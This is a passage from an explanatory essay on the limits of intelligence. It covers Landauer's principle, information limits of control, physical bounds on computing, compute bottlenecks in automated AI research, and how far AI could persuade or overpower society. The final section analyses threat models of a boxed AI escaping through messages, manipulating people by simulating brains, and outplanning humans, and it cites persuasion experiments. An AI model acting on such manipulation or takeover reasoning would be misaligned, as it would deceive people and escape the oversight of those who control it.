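The argument for Landauer's principle above relies on the second law, so it is odd to use the principle to defend that law. Earman and Norton presented this as a dilemma. If the demon obeys the second law, it fails, and Landauer's principle isn't needed to show this. If it doesn't, a principle derived from the law can't show that it fails. Bennett thinks this is the best of the objections. He defends the principle as explaining where in the cycle energy must be dissipated, and as correcting the belief that every measurement must dissipate energy.

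In 2007, James Ladyman and colleagues published a proof of Landauer's limit that also relies on the second law. They argued that if erasure took less energy than this limit, someone could build a machine that broke the second law. Norton objected in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) to the processes that the proof assumes, such as a one-molecule gas expanding almost without waste. Ladyman and Robertson defended the proof in *Landauer Defended* (2013).

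Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, avoids both assumptions by starting from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from the motion of particles. Let w0 and w1 be the average energy wasted when one procedure resets a 0 and a 1, measured in units of kT. Then:

e^-w0 + e^-w1 ≤ 1

If resetting a 0 and resetting a 1 waste the same amount, each wastes at least ln 2, or 0.693. A machine can waste less than that on one reset only by wasting more on the other. If resetting a 0 wastes 0.1, for example, resetting a 1 must waste at least 2.35. The proof assumes, among other things, that the surroundings start out random and that any traces the memory leaves in them don't affect the memory later.

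Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts an entropy minimum of k ln 2 for a reset that leaves no trace of the old bit in the surroundings, but denies that this minimum depends on ignorance of the bit's value. On the usual information-based account, erasing a bit that is 0 with 90% probability could take as little as 0.33 kT of energy, whereas Norton's minimum is 0.69 kT whatever the probability.

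He also argues that real molecular processes must create much more entropy, because random motion can undo them. If a process creates only k ln 2 of entropy, it is only twice as likely to be found complete as undone. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, more than four times as much. Myrvold replies that a process can still come as close to waste-free as one likes despite these fluctuations.

This disagreement is partly about what to count. Myrvold leaves out whatever produces the forces that steer the memory, while Norton's analysis covers the memory and everything around it. The bead's 0.72 kT supports Myrvold about the memory itself, but that figure excludes the energy used by the laser.

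Kastner returns to the idea that the demon must use energy to measure. She argues that Bennett is wrong to let the demon learn a molecule's state without using energy, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids it. She also discusses two philosophers, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, who believe that a demon is possible. On the other accounts, the demon gains no usable energy overall, whether it must use energy to learn a molecule's state or to erase that information.

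### What a bit is worth to a controller

Information also limits agents that want to keep something in order, such as a thermostat or a pilot. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure disorder by Shannon's entropy, the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all possible states, where p is the probability of each. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking, with closed-loop control, in which it observes the system first. They prove that:

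closed-loop reduction in entropy ≤ best open-loop reduction + information gathered

The information gathered is the mutual information, the amount by which the observation reduces the controller's uncertainty about the system. Each bit gathered lets the controller remove at most one bit of disorder beyond what it could have removed without observing the system.

For example, suppose a dial is equally likely to point to 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its entropy is two bits. The controller can turn it by any number of steps. Turning it blindly leaves all four positions equally likely, so the best open-loop reduction is zero. A sensor then shows whether the dial is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3), which is one bit. If it is in the upper half, the controller turns it back two steps. The dial now points to 0 or 1, so one bit of entropy remains, and no controller, however intelligent,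 could do better with this sensor.

A spring that pulls the dial to 0 from any position would remove both bits without a sensor. But it turns four states into one, so by Landauer's principle it must release at least 2 kT ln 2 of heat. Better tools can replace information here, as the drill did with the safe, but they use energy.

Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of information. If uncertainty about a quantity doubles at every step no matter how the controller acts on the system, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

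The theorem does not measure the value of order. A scout's report of which of two roads an army has taken carries at most one bit but may decide the battle. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that later researchers extended the theorem to a broader class of costs.

### Physical bounds on computing

Physics limits computers in several ways:

| Bound | What it limits | Example |
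|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat per erased bit | At least 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature |
| Margolus–Levitin | Steps per second for a given energy | 5.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein | Bits for a given size and energy | About 10^42 for one kilogram in one litre |
| Speed of light | Delay between parts | 3 × 10^-10 seconds across 10 cm |

A computer can avoid Landauer's bound by not erasing anything. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Discarding the inputs therefore loses information, but a machine that keeps them could run the step backwards. Bennett showed that any program can work this way. The machine computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the program in reverse, which clears the intermediate results without erasing them.

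The heat released per step can then approach zero, but only if the machine runs very slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which a transfer of charge that erased no information released much less heat than kT ln 2. Knowing how data was produced can also save energy. A machine that has the seed for a million pseudorandom bits can clear them by running the program that produced them in reverse, but a machine that can't find the seed must spend energy to erase every bit.

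*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) treats Landauer's principle as a strict cap on how complex an agent's changes of state can be, given its power supply. But the principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a reversible machine could exceed that cap. Even for an ordinary machine the cap is loose, since at that minimum 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

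Reversible computing is still subject to the other bounds. Margolus and Levitin show in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system's energy limits how many clearly distinct states it can pass through each second. The maximum is 4E/h, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant. The computer must contain this energy, even if it uses none of it up.

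*Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that devotes all its mass to computing. It would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits, at a temperature of a billion degrees. Its memory falls far short of the Bekenstein bound, which only black holes reach. Each bit could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed the machine, so the laptop would be much better suited to tasks that divide into many separate parts than to a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the previous result. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for stricter limits, about a thousand times lower for parallel work and a billion times lower for serial work.

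### When a computation limit is also a physical limit

Even the imaginary laptop could not solve every problem by brute force. If it tested one key per operation, it would try all 2^128 of the 128-bit AES keys in less than a trillionth of a second, but trying all the 256-bit keys would take about 7 × 10^18 years. Unless someone finds a better method than trying keys one by one, a one-kilogram machine cannot find a 256-bit key in any practical amount of time.

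Physics limits V3, the score of the best program on the agent's machine, because it limits which machines are possible. V1 does not change, since an omniscient agent would know the key and enter it. The two limits mean different things even where physics sets both.

They can also still vary separately in practice, because present machines are far from most of these bounds. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum. Engineers can therefore get much more computation from the same energy by designing better chips.

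The speed of light already constrains processor design. Light travels only 10 cm in one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor, so designers have to keep parts that communicate often close together. If chips also came close to Landauer's limit, more computation would require more energy, colder machines or slow reversible programs. Engineers could then increase an agent's computation only by giving it more physical resources or more time.

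## AI research: whether researchers or computing power set the pace

AI companies buy chips as fast as they can, but each has a limited number at any moment. Some chips serve customers, some train new models, and some run experiments to test whether researchers' ideas improve a model. AI research therefore takes both thinking and computing power. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited thinking, progress might speed up enormously, or it might stall because there were too few chips to test the ideas. Much of the dispute over I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, is about which would happen.

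The results of most AI experiments, unlike those of drug trials, follow from the program, training data and random seed, which the company already has. A perfectly rational agent could work out the results without running anything, so a shortage of chips for experiments is a computation limit. In principle, better thinking could also replace some experiments.

### How easily thinking replaces chips

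Economists use production functions to calculate output from inputs. The usual one for this question has a constant elasticity of substitution. If K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking and F is the resulting research effort, then with equal weights:

F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per unit of thinking. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1, F approaches the square root of K × L.

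Suppose that both inputs start at 1, and AI then raises thinking to 100 while computing power stays at 1:

σ = 0.5: F = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) ≈ 2

σ = 1: F = √100 = 10

σ = 2: F = (½ + ½ × √100)² ≈ 30

The differences widen as thinking becomes more abundant:

| Elasticity | Thinking × 100 | Thinking × 10,000 | Thinking × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 88 | 512 |
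| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,500 | None |

Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A fixed stock of chips caps research effort only if the inputs are complements in this sense, and at an elasticity of 0.9 the cap is so high that it would hardly matter for a long time. Thinking and chips are complements in every row of the table in the broader sense that applied to the safe. Even at an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in either input alone adds about 29 to research effort, while increasing both adds 99.

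### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show why the elasticity matters so much. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms. In their model it improves at the rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows with A. If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause explosive growth without AI, which they find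 implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by quadrupling its computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2, because 4 = 2². They fitted this relationship to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing power strong substitutes.

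A second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run on models near the size of the newest ones. Researchers may have to test their ideas on larger models as the best models grow. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

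The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Suppose that calculations become ten times cheaper while training the newest model takes a hundred times as many of them. Computing power has become cheaper, but an experiment on the scale of the newest model costs ten times as much. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the relevant input is raw computing power, they shifted spending toward something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for researchers. If the relevant input is large experiments, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because researchers could not do without it.

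The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, that assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. An error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would change the estimated elasticity if it drifted over time, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

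How much computing power limits AI research depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these extrapolations, but small tests may still reveal little about the largest models. AI might also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview beat people at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

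Whitfill and Wu, now writing with Cunningham and others, describe their own 2025 results as inconclusive. The group suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. But a doubling is a weak test. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the amount of thinking raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Few managers could tell these apart, even though the same two elasticities lead to very different results once thinking grows ten-thousandfold.

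### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even with plenty of chips, extra thinking may bring less and less progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine.

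Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Thorstad draw opposite conclusions from the history of such investments. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size within a few million years. He argues that if each improvement had needed far more natural selection than the one before, the fossils should show a slowdown. Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as it did in chess. Neither comparison fits automated research very well, because evolution did not design brains by having ideas and testing them, and better computer chips did not multiply the number of chip researchers.

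More researchers can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so each doubling takes about 80% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 35% longer. Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

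Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes no shortage of chips for experiments, so it cannot resolve the dispute over the elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In past data, making software about 2.7 times as efficient added 6.5 points to a model's score. If those points make research 2.7 times as productive in turn, the loop just sustains itself, which works out at about 15% per point. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive.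 Spread over the 16 points by which its models had improved since February 2025, that gives:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Even this generous estimate is only 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though AI's contribution per point was probably rising. Their threshold assumes that r is about 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8% and, based on the same survey, Anthropic would be just past it.

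Thinking can also have its own bottlenecks, because AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, but leaves out shortages of chips for experiments.

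### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at these questions inside a company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

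METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could easily be 1.3 or 3, according to the findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

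The test scores alone can be interpreted in other ways. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this jump also reduces the estimate to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic did not let it publish.

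METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, along with METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

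The published findings do not measure the elasticity, and their numbers are a poor basis for estimating it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. If thinking had grown twelvefold, computing power had stayed the same and research effort had doubled, the formula with equal weights would give an elasticity of about 0.55. At that value, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 2.3-fold. But people judge their own productivity poorly, the twelvefold figure applies only to the newest model, and points on a test scale are not units of research effort.

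Computing power probably did not stay the same either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. He finds that if Anthropic increased research computing in step with AI's help, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. He assumes an elasticity of 1, so his model does not estimate it either.

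One Anthropic employee told METR that the company finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". When thinking takes less effort, researchers who work this way want to run more experiments. If Anthropic supplied the extra chips for those experiments, its progress could have doubled even at an elasticity near zero.

METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident in the result. The forecast is for a company that keeps buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so even a low elasticity might not slow Anthropic much for now. A low elasticity would matter more if the supply of chips stopped growing or if AI labour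 grew much faster than it.

### How far software and chips could improve

A low elasticity would be less of an obstacle if chips could become much better or more plentiful. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
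|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 |
| Better chips, current technology | About 2 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | About 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 14 |

The software figure starts from the human brain, which by Forethought's estimate performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people do. Forethought added another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. This is the least certain of the estimates, since nobody knows how far the best possible program would surpass a brain.

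Forethought assumes that chips erase about ten bits per operation. At Landauer's limit, a joule would then power about 3 × 10^19 operations, compared with 10^13 today. Reversible computing might allow even more. The number of chips depends on the energy supply. AI uses perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold.

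Better software narrows the gap between V3 and V4 by getting more out of the agent's existing hardware. Better chips, or more of them, raise V3. If Forethought is roughly right, present AI systems have far more to gain from better software than from better chips. At a threefold improvement a year, roughly the past decade's rate according to Genewein and colleagues, 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement would take 25 years. At ten times that pace, it would take two and a half years.

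But software and chips may not be separable in this way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones, just as some improvements in chess programs depend on bigger computers. In an extreme case, capability would equal training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithm quality matched training compute, better algorithms would add nothing until the company had more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that didn't depend on having more.

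### A limit that moves

As AI improves, the main limit on AI research may shift from skilled researchers to computing power. In 2023, AI could complete only research tasks that took people seconds, so companies were probably short of skilled researchers. If AI supplies that skill, chips become scarcer, partly because chips running AI systems that do research can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

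With more chips, training time could become the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that training a new model can take three months or more. A company that made a year's progress every five weeks could not wait that long for each new model. It would have to improve existing models after their initial training or learn to train new ones faster, and nobody knows the limits of either approach.

AI can also improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. A program that writes faster code can test it within minutes on an AI company's own chips. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, expensive real-world feedback, a bottleneck that Amodei also lists. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* calls it plausible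 that AI would quickly become far better than human experts once it did all AI research, but questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding back other technologies.

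## Persuading, forecasting and overpowering human society

An AI system that tried to gain power in the world would have to deal with people, who can refuse, change their minds and fight back. Some writers think a superintelligence could overcome this with words alone, while others think human society is too unpredictable for that.

### An agent that can only send text

Suppose an AI in a sealed box can only send one person a message of 1,000 characters. With 100 possible symbols, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, possible messages. Because this number is finite, for any goal and any particular state of the world, at least one message leads to the best outcome that any of them could produce.

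Paul Christiano made a more general version of this argument, which he did not limit to text, when he was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether intelligence has an upper bound. He thinks that "a little box embedded in the universe" with a fixed goal has an optimal input-output behaviour, which is a rule that gives the best output for every possible input.

The best message could be very powerful, since it might contain tomorrow's share prices, the formula of a drug that works or the password to a bank's computers. V1 is therefore probably high even for an agent that can only write. But this does not follow from the argument itself, because every finite set of options has a best member, even if the best one achieves nothing.

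Finding the best behaviour is another matter. Suppose that the agent sends two messages and chooses each from a list of 1,000. An omniscient agent only has to pick one of a million pairs. An agent that doesn't know how the person will reply needs a policy, which fixes a first message and then a second message for each possible reply. With 1,000 possible replies, the number of policies is:

1,000 × 1,000^1000 = 10^3003

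Christiano said that nothing in the physical universe could reach the optimum, because computing it would be exponentially slow or worse. The computation would almost certainly involve simulating every possible universe.

Unlimited computation would not be enough either. The list of possible messages includes tomorrow's share prices, but it also includes every wrong set of prices, and the agent can't tell which is right from anything in the box. A codebreaker trying to read a message encrypted with a one-time pad has the same problem. The agent can't try the messages one after another, because the person will remember the earlier ones and may switch it off.

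### Chaos in brains and societies

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts a story sometimes told about such a box. The AI makes a remark that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because some step in the chain will depend on something chaotic. A remark with this effect may exist, but no agent could pick it out. AI Impacts adds that few people base their worries about AI on this story.

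Heninger and Johnson make the more modest claim that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They think that brains, like the atmosphere, can turn tiny uncertainties into large ones.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence on chaos in human brains and societies. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash with the same pattern of nerve signals. Above nine flashes a second, the pattern repeats only every second flash, above 12 it repeats only every fourth, and above 15 the response is chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, predictions of the brain's electrical activity lose one bit of accuracy every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Even at the slower rate, errors would grow by a factor of 2^120, or about 10^36, in a minute. But researchers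 disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. The evidence for whole societies is even thinner. Traffic can flow chaotically, but apparent chaos in financial markets is hard to tell from noise.

One way to manipulate a person would be to simulate their brain, try many messages on the copy and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts points out that this fails if nobody can simulate a brain accurately enough. Completely controlling a chaotic brain would also require corrections more than once a second, some of them inside the brain, and text messages are far too slow and crude for that.

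But few goals require such control. A swindler who emails false invoices to 10,000 companies cannot predict which of them will pay. If each has a 1% chance of paying, independently of the others, the swindler can expect 100 payments, give or take about ten. AI Impacts accepts that the statistics of behaviour can be predictable when individual actions are not, but warns that the statistics may also shift unpredictably.

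### Plans that survive surprises

In one of several objections to Heninger and Johnson's essay, a reader wrote that a superintelligence doesn't have to be omniscient to be far more capable than people. The reader imagines an AI that can do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do, each working at 100 times human speed. Such a system could not predict everything, but it would achieve far more than humanity does. The example is convincing for science or engineering, where the work can be divided. It is less convincing for persuasion, because ten trillion advisers would still have to share one conversation with each voter.

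Another objection is that a good planner, like a pinball expert, avoids relying on unpredictable details. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of going as predicted. If a single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once, each step has a 99% chance of success and the plan has an 82% chance. The planner's predictions are no better than before, but it now has feedback and second chances, which an agent that can send only one message lacks.

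Ongoing contact therefore matters a great deal. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson suggests that if a manipulator has to keep correcting its influence because the victim's mind is chaotic, a retreat in the countryside might be enough for the victim to escape.

The same reader points out that opponents can make themselves unpredictable. If a guard can watch only one of two doors and chooses by tossing a coin, a thief who cannot see the coin gets past half the time, however intelligent the thief is. But randomness does not help much when the guard's position is weak. With ten doors, the thief gets in 90% of the time.

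### How large an advantage is enough?

Chaos limits both sides in a contest. If neither army can forecast next month's weather, neither gains from the other's ignorance, and the better army may still win. Chaos also doesn't make long plans useless, since people have planned and carried out trips to the Moon.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be decisive. Speed is one of their candidates. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while a transistor can switch a billion times a second. Even if the work of one nerve signal took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person:

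1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

At that speed, a 14-minute conversation would last 97 days for the machine. The machine could plan every reply at length, but it would still have to wait for the other person to answer.

Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered large societies even though their brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example supports the claim that modest advantages can be decisive. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the Spanish also had steel weapons, horses, diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and tens of thousands of local allies. Some of these advantages were physical resources, and the diseases spread without anyone planning it.

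Small advantages could also matter less in jobs with long time horizons. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman found that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that intelligence helps more with short-term tasks, and that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion because many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable. It also suggests that the Swedish scores could be explained by leaders needing qualities such as charisma as well as intelligence.

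### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are far more powerful than their prehistoric ancestors, mainly because of technology rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to limit what AI systems can do in the world, however intelligent those systems are.

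Money, machines and access to computer networks give an agent power, as the drill did in the safe example. Power and intelligence can vary independently, as when a genius is in prison, but over time an agent can use one to gain the other. An intelligent agent can earn money or persuade someone to open the prison door, so a limit on its power holds only if the agent is not intelligent enough to get around it.

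Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be hard because they think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in some important areas. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Can AI out-persuade trained people?

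*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

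To give the human experts a strong chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of practice with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table gives the average shift compared with the control group.

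| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that no individual matched the AI average, and that the best person reached 9.9 points. The speed and length of the AI's replies help to explain its lead. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' pace and length (the row for the slowed AI), its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

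This restriction limited the AI's output but did not change its knowledge or program. If the AI had won mainly by choosing better words, it should have kept some of its lead when limited to 50 words per message. Most of its advantage over the best people therefore seems to have come from how much it could write. The experiment does not show what limited the debaters. They may have thought of their arguments too slowly, which would be a computation limit, or only typed too slowly, which would be a physical one.

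Longer messages let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under the restriction. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and readers could hardly tell them apart.

The amount an AI says may matter less on other subjects. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. An AI that kept its answers short wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference either. Only removing the facts and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect.

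*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with advertisements instead of people. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### From surveys to elections

Most of the effect in such experiments fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36–42% of one model's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

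Persuasion also depends on people taking part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved support for the policy by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points. The covert arguments may have been weaker, or the subject may have come up too rarely to give the chatbot enough chances to persuade.

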